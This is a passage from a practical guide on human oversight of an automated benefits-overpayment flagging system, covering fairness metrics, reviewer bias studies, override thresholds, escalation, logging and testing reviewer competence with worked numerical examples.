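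The reviewer should also be suspicious when the model treats similar cases differently. The only difference between two cleaners with the same wages and household might be a demand that the agency sent one of them and later withdrew. If the model flags only the cleaner who received it, the withdrawn demand is probably the reason, and it shouldn't count against her.

Reviewers rarely have two such files open at once, so software may help. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a counterfactual audit of individual hiring decisions, which tests whether a decision would have changed if some detail about the applicant had been different. The audit reports only biases above a chosen size. Setting this threshold too low gives reviewers many warnings about sound decisions, while setting it too high misses harm. The paper treats the results as evidence for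 a person to weigh, so the reviewer would still have to make a decision after a warning.

Finally, the file may contain a circumstance that matters under the benefit rules but is missing from the model's data, such as a hospital stay that explains why a claimant reported her wages late. Omissions like this are unfair when they affect some people more than others. They are less likely for someone with one steady job, who has few relevant circumstances to record.

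The analyst compares the groups' rates and reports them to the reviewers. She could add a line to the system brief: "Half of all flags on people with irregular earnings are wrong, compared with about one in five for everyone else." This helps reviewers decide which flags to check most carefully, but they shouldn't treat it as a quota, because cancelling half of these flags at random would remove as many correct ones as wrong ones.

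Good reviewing reduces the harm to both groups but doesn't necessarily close the gap. If reviewers catch 80% of the wrong flags in each group, 30 wrong demands remain in each. That is 1.7% of correct claims from irregular earners and 0.4% from the other group, so irregular earners are still four times as likely to get a wrong demand. Narrowing the gap at its source requires changing the model or its data. The double counting of wages may explain much of the gap, since people with irregular earnings often have two employers. A proxy target is another possible cause.

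This comparison has to continue after the system goes live. The FINDHR project, which developed tools to counter discrimination in AI-assisted hiring, recognised that even well-tested systems may discriminate in real use. Its work included a protocol for monitoring equality, according to a conference report by the European women's rights network WIDE+ (2025).

### When fairness measures conflict

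The share of correct claims that are wrongly flagged is only one measure of fairness, and other measures give quite different results for the same month.

| Measure | Irregular earnings | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims flagged | 15% | 8.75% |
| Share of correct claims with a wrong flag | 8.3% | 2.1% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 50% | 79% |
| Share of overpaid claims that the model flags | 75% | 79% |

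An official who looked only at the last row would think the model was almost fair. The agency would also pass the four-fifths rule, a rough test from US employment law that compares how often each group gets the favourable outcome and treats a ratio below 80% as a warning. Here the favourable outcome is not being flagged, which happens to 85% of irregular earners and 91.25% of everyone else, a ratio of 93%. New York City requires employers to report ratios of this kind for automated hiring tools, so the choice of measure can matter in practice.

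Some conflicts between measures are mathematical. For any group, let p be the share of claims that are overpaid, c the share of flags that are correct, and f the share of overpaid claims that the model flags. The share of correct claims with a wrong flag is then

p/(1 − p) × (1 − c)/c × f.

For irregular earners, p is 10%, c is 50% and f is 75%, which gives a wrong-flag rate of 8.3%. If two groups have different values of p, an imperfect model can't give them the same c, f and wrong-flag rate all at once, so somebody has to decide which to equalise.

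However, the benefits agency can't use the formula as an excuse, because its groups have similar values of p, 10% and 8.75%. If the model worked as well for irregular earners as for everyone else, with c and f both at 79%, it would wrongly flag 2.4% of their correct claims, compared with 2.1% for everyone else. Almost all of the gap therefore comes from the model being less accurate for irregular earners. The conflict would be serious if 30% of their claims were overpaid, because the model would then wrongly flag 9.2% of their correct claims even with c and f still at 79%.

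Practical fixes can also conflict with other aims. The agency could set a higher threshold for people with irregular earnings. To bring their rate of wrong flags down to 2.1%, it would have to cut those flags from 150 to 37. If this also cut the correct flags from 150 to 80, the agency would find only 40% of this group's overpayments, instead of 75%. Using separate thresholds also means treating people differently based on their group, so lawyers would need to check whether the law allows it.

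The official responsible for the benefit programme should make this choice, after taking legal advice and hearing from claimants, and should record the reasons. Neither the provider nor the analyst has the authority to weigh wrong demands against lost public money. Individual reviewers shouldn't make the choice either, because a claimant's chances would then depend on which reviewer handled her case.

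### Whether overseers prevent discrimination

Reviewers can also widen the gap between groups. Suppose they believe that people with irregular hours tend to hide income, so they catch only half of the wrong flags on that group but 80% of the wrong flags on everyone else. The agency would then send wrong demands on 4.2% of correct claims from people with irregular hours and 0.4% of correct claims from everyone else. The fourfold gap in the model's wrong flags would become a tenfold gap in wrong demands.

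The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals who oversee an AI system prevent discrimination or add to it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe the experiment, which took place in Italy and Germany in 2023. It had three steps:

1. A total of 528 members of the public acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance. They also received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to give back, as a stand-in for repaying a bank.
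2. The researchers trained models to predict which applicants would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.
3. A total of 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 had no AI, 474 had a fair model and 477 had a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

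The researchers ran into a fairness conflict themselves when they tried to correct the models for gender and nationality at the same time and couldn't get satisfactory results for both. They then removed both inputs, and the models' accuracy fell from over 91% to 84.5%. The models may still reflect gender, since income can partly stand in for it.

Participants knew which kind of model they had, and Gaudeul and colleagues warned those with a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. But participants were no more likely to follow the fair models than the generic ones, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice.

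The advice still affected who was successful. Professionals working without AI favoured women and Germans. With a fair model, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With a generic model, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. They therefore let some of the model's discrimination through even though they often disregarded its advice.

Participants' own biases also influenced their choices, about equally with a fair model, a generic model or no model. Before choosing, they had stated which types of applicant they preferred, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer their compatriots. Participants overrode fair advice partly to get the applicants they preferred. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias.

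In interviews, 13 of the participants discussed how they made such decisions at work. They saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted more guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) suggests giving decision-makers data on their own performance and potential biases. The benefits agency could show each reviewer how many wrong flags she catches in each group, once she has reviewed enough claims with known answers for the comparison to be reliable.

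The experiment is more relevant to hiring and lending than to overpayments. Participants chose between applicants using six facts about each, with no records to check. A benefits reviewer can usually calculate the correct payment, which leaves less room for her preferences. Participants also had no training in overseeing these models, so the experiment doesn't show whether training would have helped. Its results do support a warning from the EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for the EU's institutions, that just including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes. The EDPS often blames poor implementation or a lack of control over the system.

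### Clinicians shown a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether reviewers do better when the screen shows what the model relied on. The study included 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and ran from April 2022 to January 2023.

Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, test results and chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two patients without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with a systematically biased model's predictions. One biased model tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight people, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).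 Another relied on signs of age. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw an explanatory image that highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model had used.

| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.9 points higher (0.5 to 5.2) | 4.4 points higher (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | 11.3 points lower (7.2 to 15.5) | 9.1 points lower (4.9 to 13.2) |

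These changes are relative to the clinicians' 73.0% accuracy without AI, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals. Explanations seemed to reduce the harm from the biased models by 2.3 points, but the interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so they may have made no difference. The fall in accuracy came mainly from clinicians diagnosing conditions that patients didn't have, the same type of error as confirming a wrong overpayment flag.

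Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had made it obvious in the explanations that the model was focused entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness, and had expected clinicians to notice. In one example from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, even though the model had highlighted features outside the lungs, such as bone density.

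The clinicians answered an online survey with no patient at risk, and were younger than average, so their accuracy might have fallen by a different amount at work. The models' explanations were also highlighted images, while many newer systems give explanations in words. There is some evidence that written explanations don't solve the problem. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a 2023 study in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, although the explanations contained nontrivial errors. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compares different formats for such explanations, which earlier research had largely neglected to do.

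Warnings may work better. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports three experiments in which people classified images of tissue samples with help from a biased AI. The researchers invented the AI, the images and the diseases so that nobody could use prior knowledge. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of a warning, but harder to tell how much a warning would help a clinician who can read an X-ray herself. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the Joint Research Centre's result, where a warning about discrimination didn't make people any less likely to follow the generic model than the fair one.

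The benefits agency's safest assumption is that listing a model's reasons on the screen won't protect anyone by itself. A trainer can show reviewers real reasons, such as "nine months without earnings", and have them practise judging whether each one is relevant to the amount the agency owed. The analyst should still compare the groups' rates, because a biased model may give a plausible reason for every decision.

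### Five safety checks

An output can be unsafe without treating any group unfairly. The reviewer can check for this by asking five questions, starting with those that could make the output irrelevant:

1. Is the case within the system's intended purpose?
2. Are the inputs plausible?
3. What has the output left out?
4. How severe would the harm be if the output were wrong, and could anyone reverse it?
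5. Has the system's performance drifted?

If the claimant is self-employed, the reviewer can stop at the first question, because the benefits model's test results for self-employed people are unknown. She should set the flag aside and assess the claim from scratch. The second question helps her catch errors such as monthly earnings of €11,000 for a part-time cleaner, probably caused by a misplaced decimal point. An implausible input makes the flag worthless as evidence, but it doesn't prove that the agency paid the right amount, so she still has to find the correct figure and work out the payment.

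Starting with quick questions helps because reviewers find it hard to keep paying close attention to everything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about using what they knew of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, or concentrating on borderline cases. But a reviewer who looks only at doubtful outputs may miss one that is accurate but leaves out something essential.

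### Omissions in medical advice

Omissions can account for most of the serious errors in an AI system's advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 100 cases adapted from real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. The current version includes tests from 2026. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for their balance of benefit and harm. A model made an error of commission if it recommended a harmful action, and an error of omission if it failed to recommend an important one. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians who rated the action agreed that it was.

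Across 20 well-known language models and four specialised clinical tools, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. For example, a plan for a simple urinary infection could recommend the right antibiotic but fail to tell the patient when to seek urgent help.

The 80% figure may overstate the problem. A language model graded the advice and often counted an action as omitted when the advice only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might regard as her own job. The study also assessed the potential for harm without following any patients. Even so, a reviewer who takes the advice as a complete plan would miss the omitted steps, whoever was responsible for them.

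The models were also sensitive to irrelevant details. Wu and colleagues altered each case in ways that physicians had agreed should not change the advice, such as adding to the patient's medical history. Every model did worse on the altered cases. This is a safety problem, and it also means a system can treat similar cases differently.

People leave things out too. In a randomised part of the study, 101 US physicians each wrote plans for six cases, some with access to the language model GPT-5.4 and some without AI. The physicians did better with AI, but they often left out good recommendations from GPT-5.4. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have been better than either theirs or GPT-5.4's. A sensible exercise for reviewers is therefore to list what a good decision must cover before reading the output, then check what each leaves out that the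 other includes. If the benefits agency used a language model to draft its demand letters, every reviewer's list should include the right to appeal.

A second AI system might help with this check. Wu and colleagues found that having one model review another's advice could improve it, particularly when the models came from different companies and a strong one came last. However, some combinations did worse than a single model.

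### Severity and reversibility

The fourth question determines how much checking a case needs. The reviewer can multiply the chance that the flag is wrong by the harm it would do. Suppose a flag on a two-employer claim has a 75% chance of being wrong and would lead to a demand for €60, while a flag on an ordinary claim has a 9% chance of being wrong and would lead to a demand for €3,000. The expected wrongful charge is €45 for the first claim and €270 for the second. If the reviewer has time to investigate only one claim properly, she should choose the ordinary one, even though its flag is much more likely to be correct.

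The amount of money at stake is only a rough guide to harm, because €300 can be trivial to one household and leave another unable to pay the rent. The reviewer also has to consider whether the harm could be undone later. If a claimant is close to eviction, waiting a week for her employer to confirm her wages is a minor inconvenience for the agency and could prevent irreversible harm.

Rejecting the output can also cause harm. Wu and colleagues compared the models they tested with a plan that did nothing for the patient, and that plan had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models. In a benefits office, a reviewer who cancels a correct flag may let an overpayment run for another six months, and the claimant could then owe far more. Reviewers should compare the harm from each option, including delay.

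### Detecting drift

A reviewer can do little about the fifth question on her own. If the share of wrong flags rose from 30% to 40%, a batch of 20 would contain eight wrong ones on average instead of six, which she couldn't distinguish from an unlucky week. The analyst could check a new random sample of 200 flags every three months. The number of wrong flags in it would rise from about 60 to about 80, slightly more than chance would usually produce. The analyst could also get an earlier warning by tracking the monthly number of flags. If it jumped from 1,000 to 1,400 while the number of claims stayed the same, something would have changed in the model, the data or claimants' lives, and the analyst should find out which. The reviewer can help by reporting unfamiliar kinds of error and asking when someone last tested the model.

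A system can also perform worse when an organisation moves it to a new setting. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* found that the audit's threshold worked poorly on data distributed differently from the data used to set it, and recommends setting a new threshold on a labelled sample for each deployment. A benefits agency faces a similar problem when its mix of claimants changes, for example because a large employer moves its staff to irregular hours, though the paper's finding isn't direct evidence of drift over time.

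The analyst should look for drift in each group separately, because an overall error rate can hide it. Suppose wrong flags on people with irregular earnings rise from 150 to 200 a month, while those on everyone else fall from 150 to 100. The total is still 300 and, if the model still flags 1,000 claims a month, 30% of flags are still wrong. But 11.1% of irregular earners' correct claims are now flagged, compared with 1.4% of everyone else's. A correct claim from an irregular earner is now about eight times as likely to be flagged as one from anyone else, up from about four times.

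## Overriding, escalating and recording the reasons

The benefits agency's analyst can tell reviewers that half of the flags on people with irregular earnings are wrong, but a reviewer still has to decide what to do about each flag. She needs more options than "accept" and "override". The table lists six options, with invented deadlines that another organisation would have to replace with its own.

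| Choice | Evidence it needs | Who decides | Who must answer, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the flag | After she checks the file, the flag is unlikely enough to be wrong | Reviewer | Nobody |
| Seek more evidence | A missing fact could change the decision | Reviewer | Employer or claimant, within ten working days; payment continues |
| Override the flag | The flag is too likely to be wrong to act on | Reviewer | Nobody |
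| Escalate the case | The benefit rules are unclear, the evidence conflicts, or a mistake could cost someone their home | Senior caseworker | Senior caseworker, within two working days, or the same day if the harm is close |
| Report a fault | An error that could affect other claims | Payments analyst | Analyst, with a first reply in one working day and a finding in five |
| Stop using the system | Many flags are probably wrong, for example because of a corrupted wage file | Head of payments or a named deputy | Head of payments or deputy, within an hour |

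Overriding a tool should not require more approval than accepting its output. In Allegheny County, hotline workers needed a supervisor's approval to overrule the tool's "mandatory" label. They investigated most of the referrals that were given that label by mistake. Nobody knows how much the approval rule contributed, but it gave workers a reason to go along with a wrong score. An agency that worries about careless overrides can have a senior caseworker check a sample of them afterwards.

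Reviewers often need to do more than one of these things. If the cleaner's reviewer reports the double count but doesn't override the flag, the cleaner may lose money while the analyst investigates.

Every deadline also needs a default outcome if nobody meets it. If the senior caseworker doesn't reply within two days, the payment should continue and the case should go to her manager. Otherwise, whether a claimant gets paid could depend on how busy the caseworker is.

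Stopping the system is easier if the agency has already decided how to work without it. The ICO's *Human review*, audit advice for technical and compliance staff, suggests that an organisation could switch to manual or partly manual processing if reviewers find a problem that casts doubt on the system's competence. The organisation would agree in advance how long this fallback will run while developers fix the fault. If the benefits agency's reviewers checked 1,000 random claims a month instead, they would find about 90 overpayments, whereas the model's flags contain 700. A week's stop would therefore leave about 150 overpayments undetected, at least for the time being. The head of payments should know that figure before an emergency, so that she doesn't have to guess whether stopping is worth it.

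Many organisations seem not to have made these arrangements. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, Sharma reports from readiness assessments of about a dozen organisations that he often gets no answer when he asks for the escalation path, the threshold for suspending a system or a template for recording the event. This is a consultant's experience, not a survey. He argues that a deployer needs a named reviewer with defined authority, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally, and that an organisational chart isn't evidence of oversight.

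### When to override

Suppose the benefits agency stops a claimant's payment whenever a reviewer accepts a flag. The reviewer can then make two mistakes. She can accept a wrong flag and stop a payment that the claimant is owed, or she can override a correct flag and let an overpayment through. Let q be the chance that the flag is wrong, and suppose that wrongly stopping a payment costs k times as much as letting an overpayment through. If an overpayment counts as one unit of cost, the expected costs are:

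- accept the flag: k × q
- override the flag: 1 − q

Overriding is cheaper when k × q is greater than 1 − q, which means when

q > 1/(k + 1).

If a wrongful stop does five times as much harm as an overpayment, k is 5 and the limit is one in six, or about 17%. The reviewer should refuse to act on any flag whose chance of being wrong is above that limit.

All of the agency's flags exceed this limit before anyone opens the file. On average 30% are wrong, with a rate of 50% for people with irregular earnings and 21% for everyone else. A flag alone therefore never justifies stopping a payment. The agency would do better to switch the model off than to accept every flag. Accepting all 1,000 flags a month would wrongly stop 300 payments, at a cost of 1,500 units, whereas ignoring them all would let 700 overpayments through, at a cost of 700 units.

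Evidence from the file can bring the chance that a flag is wrong below the limit of one in six. If a claimant has only one employer and there is no letter or pending correction, the claim is one of the 680 flagged claims of which 60, or 9%, were flagged wrongly. The reviewer can accept a flag like this, although working out the correct payment herself would catch some of the remaining errors. The 9% comes from the analyst's sample of 200 flags, so the true figure could be from about 5% to 15%, which is still below the limit.

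Claims involving two employers need more work. Suppose the wage records clearly show the same pay entered twice in 135 of the 150 cases where the flag is wrong, but also appear to show it in 5 of the 50 where the flag is correct, because two real jobs happened to pay the same amount.

| What the reviewer knows | Wrong flags | Correct flags | Chance that the flag is wrong | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
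| The claimant has two employers | 150 | 50 | 75% | Open the wage records |
| The records seem to show the same pay twice | 135 | 5 | 96% | Override |
| The records show no duplicate | 15 | 45 | 25% | Ask both employers |
| Both employers then confirm separate wages | 1 | 45 | 2% | Accept |

By the formula, overriding is better than accepting at 25%, but asking the employers is better than either. An immediate override has a 75% chance of letting an overpayment through. If the average overpayment costs the agency €400, the expected loss is €300, far more than the cost of two phone calls. Further evidence is most valuable when the chance is close to the limit, because the reviewer then has most to lose whichever way she decides. If the employers never reply, she should override the flag.

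A caseworker can't tell from a file that its flag has a 25% chance of being wrong, but the analyst can calculate that figure for each type of claim and turn it into an instruction, such as "On a two-employer claim, don't stop the payment until both employers confirm the wages." The caseworker then needs to estimate the chance herself only when a file has something the instructions don't cover, which is a good reason to escalate it.

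### Who chooses the cost ratio

The five-to-one ratio is a policy choice. The data can show how often flags are wrong, but not how much worse it is to leave a household without rent money than to overpay one. Different ratios lead to very different instructions.

| A wrongful stop costs | Override if the chance of error exceeds | Flags the agency could act on without opening the file |
|---|---|---|
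| The same as an overpayment | 50% | All, though those on irregular earners are exactly at the limit |
| Twice as much | 33% | Only those on people without irregular earnings |
| Five times as much | 17% | None |
| Ten times as much | 9.1% | None |
| Twenty times as much | 4.8% | None |

Small changes in the ratio can matter too. Among the 680 ordinary claims, 8.8% of flags are wrong. At ten to one, reviewers could accept those flags after checking for a second employer, a letter and a pending correction. At eleven to one, the limit falls to 8.3%, so they would have to investigate all 680 claims, which takes about 227 hours a month.

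One argument for a lower ratio is that an overpayment also harms the claimant, who may build up a debt for months before anyone notices. An argument for a higher ratio is that the agency can often recover an overpayment later, while a family that loses its tenancy can't get it back. As with the choice between fairness measures, the official responsible for the benefit programme should choose the ratio and record why, rather than leave it to individual reviewers. She could set a higher ratio for claimants close to eviction. The law may require the agency to prove an overpayment before it stops a payment, and the choice of ratio can't lower that standard.

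### What a useful record contains

A good record lets someone who wasn't there work out what the reviewer knew, what she decided and whether she was right. Here are two invented records of the cleaner's case.

| Field | Poor record | Good record |
|---|---|---|
| System version | (blank) | Overpayment model 3.2 |
| Output | Flagged | Flagged, score 74; threshold 60 |
| What the reviewer saw | (blank) | Score; September earnings of €1,780; warning about two employers |
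| Reviewer's own finding | (blank) | September earnings were €1,160 (€540 + €620). No overpayment. |
| Evidence outside the model | Checked file | Letter from the cleaning firm, 22 September: it reported the €620 twice. Correction pending. |
| Decision | Override | Override |
| Reason | Caseworker judgement | The model counted the €620 twice, from entries dated 3 and 6 September. |
| Escalation | No | Fault report to the payments analyst, 6 October: check other claims involving this firm |
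| Outcome | (blank) | Open. Check when the correction arrives, due 2 November. |

Both reviewers made the right decision, but the agency can learn almost nothing from the poor record. A colleague who handles the cleaner's next claim won't know about the double count, and the analyst can't tell whether the fault is in version 3.2 or an older version.

A good record need not take long to write. Software can fill in the AI system's version and output and attach a copy of the screen. The reviewer types her own finding, the evidence, the decision and the reason, and notes any escalation. If the decision turns out to be wrong, the copy of the screen shows whether she ignored a warning or was never shown one.

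An override rate is weak evidence of how well a reviewer works unless the outcomes have been verified, and the analyst usually has to add those outcomes to the record. If a reviewer accepts an incorrect flag and a payment is wrongly stopped, the claimant may appeal, so the agency hears about some of these errors. Hardly anyone appeals against a payment that is too generous, so if a reviewer overrides a correct flag, the agency may never find out. The analyst should therefore investigate a random sample of overridden flags every month.

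### What regulators expect of the log

The ICO expects organisations to log when reviewers override AI decisions and why. It also expects them to log reviewers' decisions more generally, with the considerations behind each final decision, so the log should include cases where the reviewer accepts the AI's decision.

The same advice warns that reviewers can corrupt an AI system and introduce new errors. This can happen through retraining. At the invented agency whose reviewers catch only 10% of wrong flags, 270 of the 970 flags they accept each month are wrong. If the developers train the next version on those decisions, more than a quarter of its examples of overpaid claims will be false. If a reviewer instead cancels even the correct flags on claims from one employer, the next version may learn not to flag those claims, and then no reviewer will see them.

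The ICO advises organisations to test the review process on a sample of decisions and to have a way to re-review or overturn decisions, for example if one reviewer is "rogue". It also advises separate review processes for providers and deployers. The benefits agency should go further and let developers train only on verified outcomes. The log must therefore keep the reviewer's decision and the verified outcome in separate fields.

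The automatic logs that the AI Act will require deployers to keep may contain the score and the time, but the agency has to collect the reviewer's reasons itself. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short if a claimant can appeal after it ends, so the agency should keep its records at least until the appeal period ends, subject to data protection law. Under the European Commission's text of Article 26, banks and other financial institutions covered by EU rules on internal governance fulfil the Act's duty to monitor the system by following those rules, and they must keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

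Under Article 26, a deployer that has to suspend a system because of a possible risk must inform the provider or distributor and the authority "without undue delay". If it identifies a serious incident, it must "immediately" inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The article doesn't define either phrase in hours, so the agency needs its own deadline. A caseworker can't be expected to know whether a run of double-counted wages is a legal "risk", so her fault report should reach, the same day, someone who can decide that, with a lawyer's help if necessary. The contract should also set a deadline for the provider to reply to the agency, because the article doesn't set one.

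Deployers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III must also tell people when they use such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them. A claimant who knows about the model may well ask what the caseworker did with its flag, and a good record lets the agency answer.

### Records that make acceptance easier

If the software requires a reason for an override but not for an acceptance, accepting becomes the easier choice. Suppose each explanation takes three minutes and six of 20 flags are wrong. A reviewer who catches all six spends 18 minutes more on paperwork than one who accepts everything. She also has to put her name to written disagreements that others could criticise, which her colleague avoids.

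The agency would then have no evidence that anybody examined the flags it acted on. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), monitoring reports should show where reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs. Such reviewers' decisions may count as solely automated. The blog post predates the current law, but the problem it describes remains.

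The remedy is to require the same entries whether the reviewer accepts or overrides the flag. Before deciding, she states the correct payment and names the document that supports it. She can't copy the payment figure from the benefits model's output because the model doesn't give an amount owed. At two minutes each, 1,000 records a month would take about 33 hours, and the agency has to give reviewers that time.

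Managers should also avoid setting targets for accepting or rejecting AI recommendations. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has a tool called IPIC that recommends immigration cases for staff to consider. In a document from the ICO, the Home Office says staff can accept or reject each recommendation and have no targets for either. That is sensible, but requiring extra paperwork for only one choice could influence staff much as a target would.

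### Reason codes that hide the fault

Reason codes save time and are easy to count, but they can become meaningless. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined 4.4 million alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh between 2015 and 2017. The alerts came from rule-based software. Physicians could override them by choosing a reason from a menu, and they overrode 95% of them.

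| Reason recorded | Share of overrides |
|---|---|
| "Physician approved override" | 43.4% |
| "No overridden reason selected" | 37.7% |
| "Physician reviewed drug interaction" | 7.8% |
| Free text | 0.3% |
| All other options | 10.8% |

The most common reason given shows only that a physician overrode the alert. About two-thirds of the free-text entries were nonsense, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". It is hard to blame the physicians, because people who must explain themselves so often will stop giving real explanations. On the wards, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 medicines ordered. A doctor who made up a nine-milligram dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths could set off several duplicate-drug warnings.

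A menu of override reasons can also leave out the most useful one. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Users overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. They could choose reasons such as "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient", but none of the specific options let them report that the alert was wrong. Some users wrote free-text comments to disagree with the recommendation, explain that the patient couldn't tolerate the drug or complain that the alert disrupted their work.

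The benefits agency would have the same problem if its menu offered only "data error", "caseworker judgement" and "other". When version 3.3 began to misread holiday pay, reviewers would file those errors under "data error" with the misplaced decimal points, and the analyst would see a higher count but no explanation. She needs a short list of specific codes, including "new kind of error", and one compulsory line naming the document and the wrong figure. She can read everything under "new kind of error" each week and add a code when a fault recurs. Reviewers will fill in that line honestly only if they don't have to do it hundreds of times a day.

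### Logs that nobody reads

Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors* describes earlier work at Partners HealthCare, a US hospital group, on 68 faults in clinical alerts. Staff usually discovered faults through the help desk and similar channels, but a student researcher found five by chance while reading comments in which physicians had described the faults when overriding the alerts.

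In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) then searched such comments systematically. They classified every alert rule in their database with at least ten override comments, and found more faults than they expected. They recommend regularly monitoring all override comments if possible. An organisation with few staff could start by searching for words that suggest irritation, which may be a practical way to find broken alerts.

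Software can help with a large log. In *Why do users override alerts?*, researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center used a language model to summarise 3,919 comments on eight alerts. But a summary may leave out the only comment that describes a new fault, so a person should still read a sample of the originals.

The remedy takes little time at the benefits agency. If reviewers override 300 flags a month and give a one-line reason for each, the analyst can read them all in an hour or two. Her schedule should include that time, and she should reply to every fault report, because reviewers who never hear back will probably stop sending them. Colleagues also need to see the reasons. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues note in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* that other users often can't see override reasons, even when a reason refers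 the matter to somebody else.

### From repeated overrides to a repair

Overrides tend to cluster, so counting them is a good way to decide what to investigate first. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic accounted for nearly half of all overrides over six months. Dashboards showed which alerts people ignored but not why, so the team consulted a panel of more than 30 experts and interviewed staff.

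One alert warned that a patient wasn't under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Overrides rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it. But around that time the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, and interviews suggested that this had contributed to the rise.

A large number of overrides doesn't prove that a system is wrong. In Riyadh, pharmacists examined 37 cases in which physicians had overridden an alert about a new drug allergy. The alert had followed its rules in 32 of them, and the pharmacists considered only 16 of the overrides appropriate. Switching off this alert because physicians kept dismissing it would have put patients at risk. The analyst should therefore check a sample of overrides before asking for a change.

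*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued in April 2026, recommends using feedback from a model's users to improve the model, though it doesn't mention overrides by name. If a model's results persistently fall outside the bank's limits, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop it. The guidance isn't binding, and it excludes generative AI.

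The benefits agency could require the analyst to investigate whenever reviewers give the same reason for ten overrides in a month. Suppose "same pay entered twice" is the reason for 120 overrides in October. The analyst checks 20 of those claims, finds a real double count in 19 and sends the evidence to the provider. Until the provider fixes the error, reviewers stop payment on a two-employer claim only if both employers confirm the wages.

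The provider then changes the software to merge wage entries that look identical. The agency tests the change on a month of past claims and finds that it removes 135 wrong flags and 5 correct ones. Of the 860 flags left, 165, or 19%, are wrong, so a flag alone still doesn't justify stopping a payment at a ratio of five to one. If the provider also gave the model employers' letters and pending corrections, and this removed another 90 wrong flags, 75 of the remaining 770, or just under 10%, would be wrong. That average is below the limit, but the rate could be much higher for people with irregular earnings. The analyst would have to check both groups before anyone relaxed the instructions.

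## Testing reviewers and renewing their competence

The override log shows how often each reviewer disagrees with the model, but this rate is not enough to judge competence because it counts good and bad overrides together. Two reviewers with the same rate can therefore differ greatly in how well they protect claimants.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose reviewers A and B each work through the benefits agency's flags for a month. There are 1,000 flags, and 300 are wrong. A checks the files, while B changes 15.5% of the flags at random without opening any files.

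| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags changed, out of 1,000 | 155 | 155 |
| Wrong flags changed, out of 300 | 120 | about 47 |
| Correct flags changed, out of 700 | 35 | about 108 |
| Wrong flags let through | 180 | about 253 |
| Catch rate | 40% | 15.5% |
| Wrongful override rate | 5% | 15.5% |

A manager needs both the catch rate and the wrongful override rate, because a reviewer who cancelled every flag would have a perfect catch rate.

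The signal-detection measure d′ is the distance between the two rates' positions on the normal curve. A's positions are −0.25 (for 40%) and −1.64 (for 5%), so her d′ is about 1.4. B's two rates are equal, so B's d′ is zero.

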